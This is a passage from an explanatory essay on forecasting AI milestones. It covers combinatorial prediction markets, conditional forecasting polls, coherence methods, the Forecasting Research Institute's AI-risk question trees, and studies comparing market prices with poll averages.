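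Modularity saves work when the recorded links between questions are right, but it spreads mistakes when they are wrong. If a trader raises P(H) from 0.4 to 0.8, the market keeps P(R given H) at 0.5 and moves P(R) from 0.26 to 0.42. If the only news is a model trained narrowly on METR's tasks, P(R) should have stayed at 0.26, so the market has introduced an error. Somebody has to notice and lower P(R given H) to 0.30. The market offers a reward for this correction, since the trader who makes it would gain 33.6 if H happened without R, though they would lose 51.1 if both happened.

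The reward may be small. If the researcher is right about the 60%, and the market is right that H has a 40% chance, her expected profit is 0.4 × (0.6 × 18.2 − 0.4 × 22.3), or about 0.8. To earn it she must risk 22.3, perhaps until the end of 2028. Raising b would increase her profit and her risk in proportion, so her expected profit per dollar staked would stay the same.

### Milestones measured on a scale

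H is a yes-or-no event, but the 80% time horizon behind it is a number. One trader may have a view on how long the horizon will be at the end of 2027, while another may have a view only on what would follow if it were around eight hours. A contract that pays in proportion to the horizon suits the first trader, and contracts on separate ranges suit the second, but each type is awkward for the other trader.

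Hanson proposed contracts that can both serve as conditions and give an expected value. The organiser picks a set of points on the scale, say 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, with one contract for each. If the horizon lands on a point, that contract pays a dollar. If it lands between two points, their contracts split the dollar according to how close each one is. A horizon of ten hours would pay 75 cents on the eight-hour contract and 25 cents on the 16-hour one. Traders can then use the eight-hour contract as a condition ("if the horizon is around eight hours"). The expected horizon is the sum of each point multiplied by the price of its contract, as long as the horizon stays between the lowest and highest points. The organiser can add more points later if progress goes beyond the scale, though finer detail can increase the subsidy.

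### A billion joint outcomes

All of this is easy to compute with two questions. With 30, the market has to track the probability of each of about a billion joint outcomes, and every trader's holdings in each. In 2003, Hanson put the practical limit for a complete table of these outcomes at about that size, and faster computers don't help much because each extra question doubles the table. Sun and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Chen, Fortnow and colleagues that maintaining exact prices under the logarithmic rule is in general NP-hard, which means that every known algorithm takes impractically long in the worst cases.

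A market maker can instead approximate prices, as the public combinatorial market Predictalot did by random sampling. Hanson warned that traders could exploit such approximations. If traders can recognise cases where the market maker's estimates are too high, they can sell at those prices, buy the same thing through a combination of other contracts, and repeat the process at the sponsor's expense. To guarantee a limit on its losses, a market maker must accept bets only at prices it can compute exactly.

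A combinatorial market can compute exact prices by using a Bayesian network in which each event depends directly on only a few others. If each of the 30 questions depends directly on at most two others, the network needs at most 120 conditional probabilities to determine the probability of each of the roughly one billion outcomes.

To see how a trade passes through such a network, add a third invented event, L, in which a government begins licensing automated AI researchers by the end of 2029. Suppose L has a probability of 0.4 if R happens and 0.1 if it doesn't, and that once we know about R, it makes no difference to L whether H happened. P(L) is then 0.26 × 0.4 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.178. The computer doesn't need the full table of eight outcomes. It stores one small table for H and R and another for R and L, and it can recover any joint probability from

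P(H, R, L) = P(H, R) × P(R, L) / P(R).

This arrangement is a junction tree. Each small table covers a group of questions called a clique, and neighbouring cliques share questions, here just R. When the researcher raises P(R given H) to 0.6, the computer changes the H–R table and finds that P(R) is now 0.30. It uses that figure to update the R–L table, multiplying the entries with R by 0.30/0.26 and those without R by 0.70/0.74. P(L) is then 0.19. In a larger tree, the computer would continue from table to table until every forecast was up to date.

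In exchange, this method restricts what people can bet on. Sun and colleagues' software can handle a conditional bet exactly only if all the questions in it belong to the same clique. Someone who thinks H would frighten a government into licensing, with or without R, cannot record that view, because H and L are in different cliques. The organiser could link H directly to L, which would put all three events into one table of eight entries. A table that size is manageable, but a clique of 11 yes-or-no questions needs 2,048 entries and one of 21 needs about two million.

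Sun and colleagues generated random networks of 30 to 960 questions and timed how long the market locked while it processed a trade. The time depended much more on how densely the questions were linked than on how many there were. Networks whose largest cliques had about 11 questions ran easily, but performance dropped noticeably with cliques of about 21. They also simulated 100 traders on a 37-question network with small cliques. The market turned away 4% of trades at eight trades a minute, and 14% at 30 a minute, because it was still processing an earlier one. These figures date from 2012 and come from unoptimised software. Laskey and colleagues later reported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000.

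AI milestones may be harder to fit into a sparse network than these numbers suggest, because many of them depend on the general pace of progress. If that pace is a question in the market, each milestone can link to it and the cliques stay small. If it isn't, every milestone carries some information about every other, so a sparse network leaves out real connections. An organiser could use a measurable stand-in for the pace, such as METR's time horizon, but it would capture only part of what the milestones have in common.

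SciCast, a forecasting market for science and technology, let traders propose missing links between questions. Laskey and colleagues explain that it required a minimum investment for each new link, which was larger for links that needed more computing. Hanson foresaw that if a market drops a link to save computing time, people who have already bet on it can no longer easily reverse their bets.

### Using one stake for several bets

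A market has to make sure traders can pay if they lose. The crude way is to set aside the full possible loss on each bet separately. Laskey and colleagues give the example of a trader with $10 who spends $7 on a contract that pays $10 if an event happens and $3 on one that pays $10 if it doesn't. She is certain to get $10 back, but this method would stop her from trading until the event resolved.

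A market that records each trader's assets in every joint outcome can do better. Say our researcher began with 100. After her bet on R given H, she has 118.2 if both events happen, 77.7 if H happens without R, and still 100 if H fails. She then decides that the probability of R is also too low if H fails, and raises P(R given not H) from 0.1 to 0.2. This bet gains 69.3 if R happens without H and loses 11.8 if neither happens. The possible losses on the two bets add up to 34.1, but she can't lose both, because the first bet counts only if H happens and the second only if it fails. The most she can lose is 22.3, so the rest of her money remains available for other trades.

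The saving grows with the number of conditions. Suppose someone wants to buy R conditional on each of ten years in which the eight-hour threshold might first be reached, at 50 cents each. Each purchase is refunded if the threshold is first reached in a different year. Without reuse of assets, the purchases lock up $5. But the threshold can first be reached in only one of the ten years, so at least $4.50 is certain to be refunded.

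With many questions, finding a trader's worst outcome is as hard as finding prices, since there may be a billion outcomes to check. Sun and colleagues found that the same method works for both. A trader's assets change by the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so they split into small tables in the same way as the probabilities. The computer keeps a second junction tree for each trader, searches it for the outcome that would leave her with the least, and uses the result to calculate in advance how far she can move a price. With assets of 100 and b = 100, the researcher could originally have moved P(R given H) anywhere between 0.18 and 0.82.

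### Removing contradictions without a joint distribution

Some designers gave up the full joint distribution to keep every combination open to trade. Laskey and colleagues describe one such method, which Dudík and colleagues proposed in 2012 and later used in a large market on US elections. Related contracts share some information, and the market maker uses optimisation to look for certain kinds of arbitrage (sets of trades that make a profit whatever happens). When it finds an opportunity, it adjusts prices to remove it. The sponsor's losses are still limited.

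Suppose a contract on reaching the eight-hour threshold by the end of 2027 costs 40 cents, and the same contract for the end of 2028 costs 35 cents. Reaching it by the later date can't be less likely, so a trader could buy the 2028 contract, sell the 2027 one, and keep at least five cents. A market maker that enforced this constraint would correct the prices without waiting for a trader to notice. That would be useful with deadlines for every quarter and several thresholds for each.

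However, prices can be free of arbitrage and still misstate how events are linked. Suppose separate contracts on H, on R, and on both together trade at 0.40, 0.26 and 0.20. A strong new model comes out, and traders push H up to 0.80 without touching the others. No combination of these contracts guarantees a profit, so a program that only removes arbitrage would not change the prices. Yet they now imply that R has a 25% chance if H happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't, as if progress in programming made an automated researcher less likely. A market using the logarithmic rule with a joint distribution would have moved R to 0.42 and the contract on both events to 0.40. The method of Dudík and colleagues therefore suits questions with strong logical ties, such as a series of deadlines, better than pairs like H and R, whose connection is a matter of judgment.

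### Related contracts on present exchanges

Large public exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi mostly use a simpler design, with a separate order book (a list of offers to buy and sell) for each contract. No joint distribution connects the books, so related prices stay consistent only if traders find it worthwhile to correct them.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. Nearly all of it came from trades within individual markets, where the prices of mutually exclusive outcomes, or of the "yes" and "no" sides of one contract, didn't add up to a dollar. The sums they list for trades across different markets total only about $95,000.

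Their search for links between markets shows why that second figure is so low. They used a language model to compare 46,360 pairs of political markets that ended on the day of the 2024 US election. The model classed 1,576 pairs as dependent, and 13 remained after an automatic check and a manual one. One of these paired a market on who would win the popular vote with a market on whether the popular-vote winner would become president. Most of the false positives that reached the manual check either had a looser connection, such as who would win a swing state and who would win the whole election, or came from the model confusing one election result with another. Combinatorial markets are designed for these looser connections, because they offer no guaranteed profit and so arbitrage can't keep prices consistent with them.

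The $40 million figure is open to serious doubt. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter tests to the same twelve months and found $291,424. Saguillo and colleagues had counted purchases by one trader within about an hour of each other as a single strategy, and had estimated the price of any missing pieces. Gebele and colleagues required either a complete set of contracts bought within ten minutes or a recorded conversion of contracts bought seconds earlier. They also left out supposed mismatches between "yes" and "no" on one contract, because Polymarket matches both from a single book. When they rebuilt those books from a week of 2026 data, the two sides mirrored each other except for 20 isolated glitches. They describe the two totals as measures of different things, which is fair, but much of the larger total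 rests on inference, which weakens it as evidence of wildly incoherent prices.

Their more useful finding is about how quickly a trader gets her money back. Suppose traders are betting on which of three companies will be first to pass the eight-hour threshold, and exactly one must win. One "No" contract on each company will pay $2 in total. If the three cost $1.95, a trader can buy them and have Polymarket convert them into $2 at once. One "Yes" contract on each company will pay $1 in total. Polymarket has no conversion in that direction, so if the three cost 95 cents, she has to hold them until the market settles to make her five cents, which could take years on a question about AI.

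Gebele and colleagues examined order books for sampled hours in April and May 2026. They found 2,098 episodes in which the "yes" side was too cheap and only 36 in which the "no" side was. They estimate that, on events listed up to the end of 2025, traders made $1.09 million using conversions and about $32,000 by holding complete sets to settlement. In a period before conversion existed, the two sides had similar numbers of episodes. Polymarket also changed its trading system between those periods, so the comparison can't prove that conversion caused the difference, but we would expect such a difference if releasing traders' money helps keep prices consistent. Kalshi returns collateral that a trader's combined positions make unnecessary, which is a limited form of the asset reuse in combinatorial markets.

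Both exchanges have also begun to sell combinations. According to Kalshi's *Combos*, a customer can bundle several outcomes into a contract that pays a dollar if all of them come true. The price comes from a request for quotes, and there is no trade if no market maker responds. Polymarket's *How Combos Work* describes a similar auction, in which market makers have 400 milliseconds to submit a price and the customer has ten seconds to accept the best one. Every outcome must come from a market that Polymarket has opened to combinations.

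A combination can carry the same information as a conditional bet. If H costs 40 cents and "H and R" costs 20, the implied probability of R given H is 50%. The researcher who believes it is 60% could buy one "H and R" contract and sell half a contract on H. The sale covers the cost of the purchase, so she gains 50 cents if both events happen, loses 50 cents if H happens without R, and breaks even if H does not happen.

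But she would need somebody to quote her a price, which is Hanson's thin-market problem again. Kalshi warns that longer combinations, less active markets and events that are still far off may attract fewer quotes, and that eligible events tend to appear close to their start time. Its examples are from sport and entertainment. *Best prediction market combos at Kalshi, Polymarket*, from CBS Sports in late 2026, promoted combinations on American football and basketball on both exchanges. Even if she found a quote for "H and R", her purchase wouldn't move the price in R's own order book. Another trader would have to see the deal, work out what it implied, and decide that correcting R's price was worth the money.

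## The case for linking questions in polls

A poll can link two questions by collecting conditional forecasts. The researcher who couldn't find anyone to quote her a price for "H and R" could give her forecast in such a poll, because nobody has to take the other side of a bet.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that forecasting research has concentrated on accuracy and neglected the choice of questions. Someone with a forecast for 2100 needs to know which events of the next few years should change it. On this view, linked questions may be more useful for showing people which events to watch than for improving accuracy.

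### Repairing inconsistent answers

People who answer linked questions often contradict themselves. Suppose a forecaster gives R a probability of 0.30 and "H and R" a probability of 0.36. She can't be right about both, because R happens whenever H and R both happen. Coherence adjustment changes her answers to obey the rules of probability while keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible. Here, both answers become 0.33.

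| Outcome | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| H and R | 0.8996 | 0.8978 |
| R without H | 0.6196 | 0.5578 |
| No R | 0.2196 | 0.2178 |

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that, under any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible outcome. No alternative scores better than a coherent set in every outcome.

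This can be proved geometrically by plotting each pair of forecasts as a point, with P(R) on the horizontal axis and P(H and R) on the vertical axis. The outcomes in the table are the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome. The point (0.30, 0.36) lies just outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point on the edge, (0.33, 0.33), brings it closer to all three corners. The error falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018.

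Other scoring rules measure distance differently. Under the logarithmic score, the nearest pair assigns 0.329 to each event, found by averaging the two log-odds and converting back to a probability. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which there is exactly one nearest set.

An improvement of 0.0018 is tiny, and the guarantee covers only the total squared error. If R doesn't happen, the squared error on R alone rises from 0.09 to 0.109, so a planner who cares only about R is worse off. The adjusted pair also implies that R can't happen without H, which the forecaster never claimed.

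For a group, the simple average is coherent if every member is coherent and answers every question. Suppose one person gives R 0.26 and "H and R" 0.20, while a specialist skips R and gives "H and R" 0.40. The averages are 0.26 for R and 0.30 for "H and R", which is incoherent even though each person's answers are coherent. Osherson and Vardi proposed finding the coherent forecasts with the smallest total squared difference from all the individual answers, and Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues use this principle in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. The method gives both events 0.287 in this example, and it gives the simple average if everyone is coherent and answers everything. The group's 2008 article, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, presents the method as a way to let experts choose which questions they answer.

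Finding the nearest coherent set of forecasts is NP-hard in general, as is computing exact prices in a combinatorial market. Predd and colleagues approximate it by repeatedly adjusting the forecasts for small groups of related questions, one group at a time. This works because people rarely forecast combinations of more than about three events.

The adjustment can pass some new information from one question to another. Suppose a strong new model comes out and people raise H to 0.80 and "H and R" to 0.40, but nobody updates R, which stays at 0.26. The nearest coherent set gives R and "H and R" 0.33 each, when the right figures are 0.42 and 0.40. The forecast for R improves and the one for "H and R" gets worse, because the method moves both equally, whichever is out of date. Overall, the expected error due to the stale forecast halves, from 0.026 to 0.013. But this works only if the organiser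 has asked about "H and R".

### Giving consistent people more weight

An organiser can also treat contradictions as a sign of careless answers. In coherence weighting, which Karvetski and colleagues developed in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), the organiser measures how far each person's answers are from the nearest coherent set and gives more weight to people whose answers are closer.

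Suppose one person gives H a probability of 0.7 and, later in the survey, gives "not H" 0.5. The nearest consistent answers are 0.6 and 0.4. A second person answers 0.4 and 0.6, which are already consistent. After adjustment, the simple average for H is 0.5. If the organiser gives the consistent person twice the weight, the weighted average is 0.467.

Unlike weights based on past scores, weights based on coherence need no track record. They can also take little time to collect. In *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, Olson and Karvetski (2013) measured coherence by asking for only two judgments beyond the one of interest. Papers reporting experimental gains in accuracy include *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, which used forecasts of the 2008 US election from about 16,000 people.

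Consistent answers can still be uninformed. A person who gives 50% to both H and "not H" earns a perfect coherence score, as does anyone who subtracts their first answer from 1 to get the second.

### Growing a tree from an interview

Both methods start from questions somebody has already chosen. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to work out which questions to ask, using the risk of extinction from AI as their test case. They held interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts, most of them worried about that risk, and three superforecasters. Their "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

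Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction. They then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a nearer date, often 2030, and that would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best event, made it more specific, and said what their probability of extinction would be if it happened. The interviewer then took them through two later dates, usually looking for increasingly strong signs of danger. This chain of reasoning becomes a conditional tree when each event is drawn with one branch where it happens and one where it doesn't.

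Experts' ideas were rarely precise enough to forecast, so a separate team rewrote them. One expert worried that AI might deprive large numbers of people of control over their own lives. The team turned this into a question with five alternative tests for 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers then put a shortlist into a longer survey with about 20 minutes per question. For each question, people estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if the event happened.

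### What a question is worth

From these answers, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects its outcome to change their view. With H as the early question and R as the distant one, the formula is

VOI = P(H) × D(P(R given H), P(R)) + P(not H) × D(P(R given not H), P(R)),

where

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

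D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra logarithmic score a forecaster should expect from saying q when the right probability is p. For the invented probabilities, D is 0.131 if H happens and 0.081 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.4 × 0.131 + 0.6 × 0.081, or about 0.101.

The most valuable question possible is R itself, which would remove all the uncertainty and has a value of 0.573, so H resolves 17.6% of the uncertainty about R. A question about a more dramatic event can be worth much less. For example, a question about a breakthrough that would raise the probability of R from 0.26 to 0.9, but has only a 2% chance of happening, resolves about 3.3%.

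The percentages in the study were mostly far lower, and the two groups who answered the survey valued different things.

| Event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of money, voting or other basics by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers must shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
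| No AI is both generally capable and aligned by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a well-known Turing test bet by 2030 (existing question) | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 (existing question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The researchers used the superforecasters' answers to compare 13 of their own questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that closed by 2030, the researchers' questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those that closed later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

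I would put little weight on the figure of nine.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that popular questions weren't written to inform a forecast of extinction. Only seven or eight people rated each question, and one person accounts for most of the 3.55% in the table's first row. That forecaster gave the lockout a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question therefore resolved 25% of that person's uncertainty, but only about 0.5% on average for the other seven. The experts also rated the existing question on human-level intelligence above most of the new ones, which complicates the comparison.

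The superforecasters also assessed all 16 combinations of four leading questions. If all four events happened, they would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as before, and if none did, 0.3 times. But their average probability of extinction had already risen from 0.25% to 0.94% since the main survey, after two of them revised their answers upwards. In a group this small, a few revised answers can make a tree outdated before any of its events happen.

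The trees are more convincing as a way to examine disagreements. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from another Forecasting Research Institute project, likewise found that worried and sceptical participants would learn most from different questions. The worried group would learn most from questions about research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrated harm. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that someone who rejects another person's forecast can also borrow its structure and fill in their own probabilities.

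### Linked questions on public platforms

Metaculus offers a simpler version to anyone with an account. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a "parent" question and a "child" question, where forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves "yes" and another if it resolves "no". In its example, the community gave Alphabet, which owns Google, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and 44% if it didn't. The overall forecast for Alphabet should lie between those two figures, so a reader can check the pair against a separate poll on the child question.

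Later in 2023, the site began allowing dates and quantities as child questions, according to *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions*. That suits AI milestones because forecasters can give one set of dates for an automated researcher if H happens and another if it doesn't.

The Forecasting Research Institute has put part of its tree on Metaculus as a series called "Conditional Trees: AI Risk", which pairs the extinction question with each of four early indicators. The series opened in August 2024 and, according to Metaculus, runs until July 2100, so its questions were available to forecasters throughout 2025 and 2026.

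Foretell, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, linked questions without asking for conditional forecasts. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) adapted psychologist Philip Tetlock's proposal to use clusters of short-term questions to inform a large one. It described three scenarios for 2025, involving US-China tensions and the fortunes of the AI industry, then identified trends that would precede each scenario and measurable quantities for each trend. A crowd was asked to forecast those quantities.

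Each score measures how far the crowd expected a quantity to depart from its past trend. For 2021, forecasters expected US–China trade of $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection from past data. Dividing that gap by the width of the projection's 95% interval, $156 billion, gives a score of 0.9. The other three measures of tension scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the average of all four was 0.6.

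This requires little of forecasters, but analysts must decide how the questions are linked. Giving trade half the weight and military incursions a tenth would raise the average to 0.8, and forecasts cannot show which weights are right. Rising tension also featured in two of the three scenarios, so it was evidence against the third but did not help distinguish between the other two. Page and colleagues chose not to combine the trends into a score for each scenario until they had more measures, because combining them would magnify such errors. In January 2022, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger forecasting programme for the US government, according to CSET.

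### Conditions that never come true

Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. If the condition H fails, nobody finds out whether 0.5 was a good estimate of P(R given H). Forecasters still do best by answering honestly, but they gain little from answering carefully. Correcting P(R given H) from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the expected Brier score by 0.01 if H happens. If H has a 40% chance, the expected improvement is therefore 0.004. The forecaster who found the lockout so informative gave it a 0.5% chance, which reduces the expected improvement to 0.00005.

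Markets have this problem too, because they refund conditional bets when the condition fails. An organiser can reduce it by choosing conditions with a reasonable chance of happening, which is one benefit of the 10% minimum in the interviews. Another option is reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends for questions that can't be settled soon. Top forecasters predict one another's judgments, so the organiser can score them straight away. But if they all share a mistaken belief about AI, the forecasters who best predict the resulting judgments will score highest, even though those judgments are wrong.

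McCaslin and colleagues also suggest returning to the forecasters once the early questions resolve, to check whether they update their forecasts as they said they would. If H happens, people who gave P(R given H) as 0.5 should put R near 0.5, unless other news has changed their view. This would test whether the tree describes how the forecasters think, but not whether they are right.

### Too many pairs

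Spending 20 minutes on each of the 75 questions would have taken every forecaster 25 hours. The one-minute round avoided that but was a poor filter, especially for the experts. The researchers had included one low-ranked question at random, on AI systems buying goods and services by themselves, and the experts rated it second among the 2030 questions. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions, and only four to six answered each question. Forecasting combinations of events would take even more time, because each extra event doubles the number of combinations.

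Respondents also found the task confusing. Their answers often implied a higher probability for the early event and extinction together than for extinction overall, and the survey software had to prompt them to try again.

Organisers can reduce the work involved. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, and using language models or paid crowds to generate or filter questions. Coherence adjustment can combine partial answers, so an organiser can also divide the questions among participants. Twenty questions form 190 pairs, which 38 people could cover once by answering five different pairs each. One answer per pair is little to base a forecast on, though, so the organiser would still need either a large panel or a good idea of which pairs to leave out.

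### Conditional probability and causation

With P(R given H) at 0.5 and P(R given not H) at 0.1, it is tempting to conclude that preventing H would make R much less likely. The probabilities don't show that. Suppose both events depend on whether AI progress is rapid, and neither affects the other. Rapid progress has a 90% chance if H happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. R has a 55% chance under rapid progress and a 5% chance otherwise. Then

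P(R given H) = 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

P(R given not H) = 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1.

These are the same two figures, but here a government that blocked H without slowing progress would leave R at 0.26.

Supporters of linked questions accept that one event need not cause the other. Metaculus tells people writing question pairs that a single factor may cause both events, and McCaslin and colleagues didn't restrict their trees to causes. Someone who only wants early warning doesn't need a cause, because H is good evidence that R is coming even if H doesn't cause R.

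Policy questions are harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts among the institute's work, and a government might well ask how likely R would be if it introduced strict licensing. But governments are more likely to introduce licensing when an automated researcher already looks close, so P(R given licensing) could be high even if licensing slowed the research. An organiser could instead ask about licensing introduced for reasons unrelated to progress in AI. That question is closer to what the government wants to know, but governments would rarely introduce licensing for such reasons, so the organiser could almost never score the answers.

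## Whether market prices beat averaged polls

Before deciding how to link questions, an organiser has to choose between asking people for probabilities and letting them trade. Several research teams have tried both on the same questions. Their results look contradictory, mostly because some teams compared the market with a plain average of people's probabilities and others with a heavily adjusted average.

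Comparisons with election polling don't help with this choice. *Are Betting Markets Better* (2025), for example, compares betting markets such as Polymarket with polls that ask people how they will vote. A market could well beat that kind of poll and still lose to a prediction poll.

### Football forecasts on the day of the game

Chen and colleagues compared their pools of football forecasts with prices from two markets. On TradeSports people bet real money, and on NewsFutures they bet play money that they could spend on prizes. The contest's 1,966 entrants had to submit their probabilities by noon on the day of each game, so the researchers used each market's last price before noon.

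| Forecast (210 games) | Mean squared error | Predicted favourite won |
|---|---|---|
| NewsFutures price | 0.2114 | 67.6% |
| TradeSports price | 0.2118 | 65.2% |
| Simple average of contest entries | 0.2174 | 68.6% |

Guessing 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The markets' lead of about 0.006 could easily be luck, because randomly swapping forecasts between a market and the average produced a bigger gap about four times in five.

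An earlier study of the same contest had found the NewsFutures market significantly more accurate than the average forecast. Chen and colleagues attribute the different results to how each study handled missing forecasts. The contest organisers counted anyone who skipped a game as having said 50%, and the earlier study used their figures. For one game, only 960 people sent in a forecast, and the organisers filled in 50% for the other 1,006. If the 960 had averaged 70%, this would have pulled the average down to about 60%. When Chen and colleagues left out the missing forecasts, the market's lead was no longer significant.

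Later work on sport suggests the same. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared markets with polls and statistical models on thousands of sporting and film events. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) describe the football result as a tiny edge for the betting markets. They add that fans constantly see betting odds, so their forecasts may partly repeat the market's.

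The football contest also favored the simple average because every forecast was for a game that same week, so the average didn't include forecasts that were months old.

### One trial, two verdicts

The simple average did worse on questions about wars and elections, which can stay open for months. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers more than 2,400 people and 261 events from the US intelligence community's tournament. The researchers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, they randomly assigned participants to trade in a market, answer polls alone, or answer polls in teams of up to 15. The trial ran for two ten-month seasons and left out superforecasters. With no market maker, traders could deal only with one another.

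In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. The team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, put the reduction in error at 10–20%. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

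Both verdicts are fair, but which one applies depends on whether the organiser has past scores. A market price already gives more weight to the latest information and to traders who have made money, whereas a simple average gives a poor forecaster's three-month-old guess as much weight as a good forecaster's guess from this morning. An organiser starting a poll without past scores can do little to improve on that average except drop old answers, and on this evidence would have been better off with a market. An organiser with a season or two of scored forecasts could expect a poll to match or beat the market. Teamwork may explain part of the polls' advantage, though, because the polls that beat the market were team polls.

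### Asking traders what they believe

Market prices and poll averages usually come from different people with different information, so it is hard to tell whether trading itself helps. Dana and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same people do both. They studied 535 volunteers whom the Good Judgment Project had randomly assigned to a market in the third year of its tournament. Each volunteer had to state the probability of an event, from 0 to 100, before placing an order.

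The 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal before 2014, were open for 102 days on average. The scores below use the doubled scale, on which a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.5.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| With more weight on people with good records | 0.217 |
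| With extremizing as well | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the fully adjusted beliefs | 0.210 |

The simple average of the poll was much less accurate than the market price, but discarding old answers closed more than half the gap. Weighting by past accuracy then made the poll more accurate than the market, and extremizing improved it a little more. Dana and colleagues had set the size of these adjustments using earlier years of the tournament, not the questions they were scoring.

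The adjusted beliefs beat the price by 0.017, which is equivalent to assigning the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%, but this lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The average of prices and beliefs had the same lead over the price, and in that case it was significant (p = 0.004). Because the price makes up half of the average, the two forecasts can't be far apart, so the gap between them varies less from one question to the next. The average beat the price on 85% of the questions.

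So the traders knew something that their trades didn't convey. The correlation between their stated beliefs and the prices they offered was only 0.66. In 16% of orders, traders bought above their own stated probability or sold below it, as if someone who thought an event 45% likely had paid $65 for a contract that would pay $100 if it happened. Many of them were probably closing out a profitable bet, which is sensible for a trader but misleads anyone who reads the price as a forecast.

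The study is stronger evidence for adding a question about traders' beliefs to a market's order form than for replacing the market with a poll. These traders could see the current price and the best offers when they stated their beliefs, and people in a stand-alone poll would not have that help. The order form needn't ask for beliefs for long. In a simulation that used the stated beliefs only for the first 30 days of each forecasting question, the mixture still scored 0.218, which keeps about half the improvement.

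In a controlled experiment by Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019), each participant knew only some of the facts needed to work out exactly what an asset was worth. Prices from an order-book market clearly beat both the mean and the median of individual estimates. Averaging performs worst when information is divided this way. This could happen with AI milestones if a few laboratory employees had seen unpublished results and were free and willing to trade. Most of the tournament's questions, however, concerned public events that everyone could read about.

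### Market makers and superforecasters

The markets in both tournament trials used order books, which work poorly when trading is thin. Hanson designed his market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule, to overcome this weakness. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a direct test of the market maker from the tournament's third season. The test randomly assigned 664 people to an order-book market and 679 to one using Hanson's rule, with 147 questions in each.

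The market maker was more accurate than the order book, with a Brier score of 0.211 against 0.245 on the doubled scale (p = 0.024). Its lead was largest soon after a question opened and had almost disappeared by the time it closed. The order book did worst on questions with few traders, though that pattern was weak. These results are good support for Hanson's argument about thin markets. They do not test his larger proposal, because each question had its own market maker and a trade on one question could not move the price on another.

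It also changes how to read the result from Dana and colleagues. Their traders used an order book in that same season, so the stated beliefs had matched the weaker kind of market.

In the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues compared team polls with the better kind of market on 136 questions. They ran each system once with ordinary forecasters and once with superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season.

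| Crowd | Market price | Simple average of poll | Adjusted poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (404 traders, 430 in polls) | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters (122 traders, 139 in polls) | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.156 |

Among ordinary forecasters, the market beat the simple average but lost to the adjusted poll, which is the usual order. Among superforecasters, even the simple average slightly beat the market. Across both groups, the adjusted polls led the market by 0.015 with a standard error of 0.010, which the researchers call a statistical tie. The data are compatible with anything from a poll advantage of about 0.035 to a market advantage of about 0.005, so the trial did not establish which system is better or that they are equally good.

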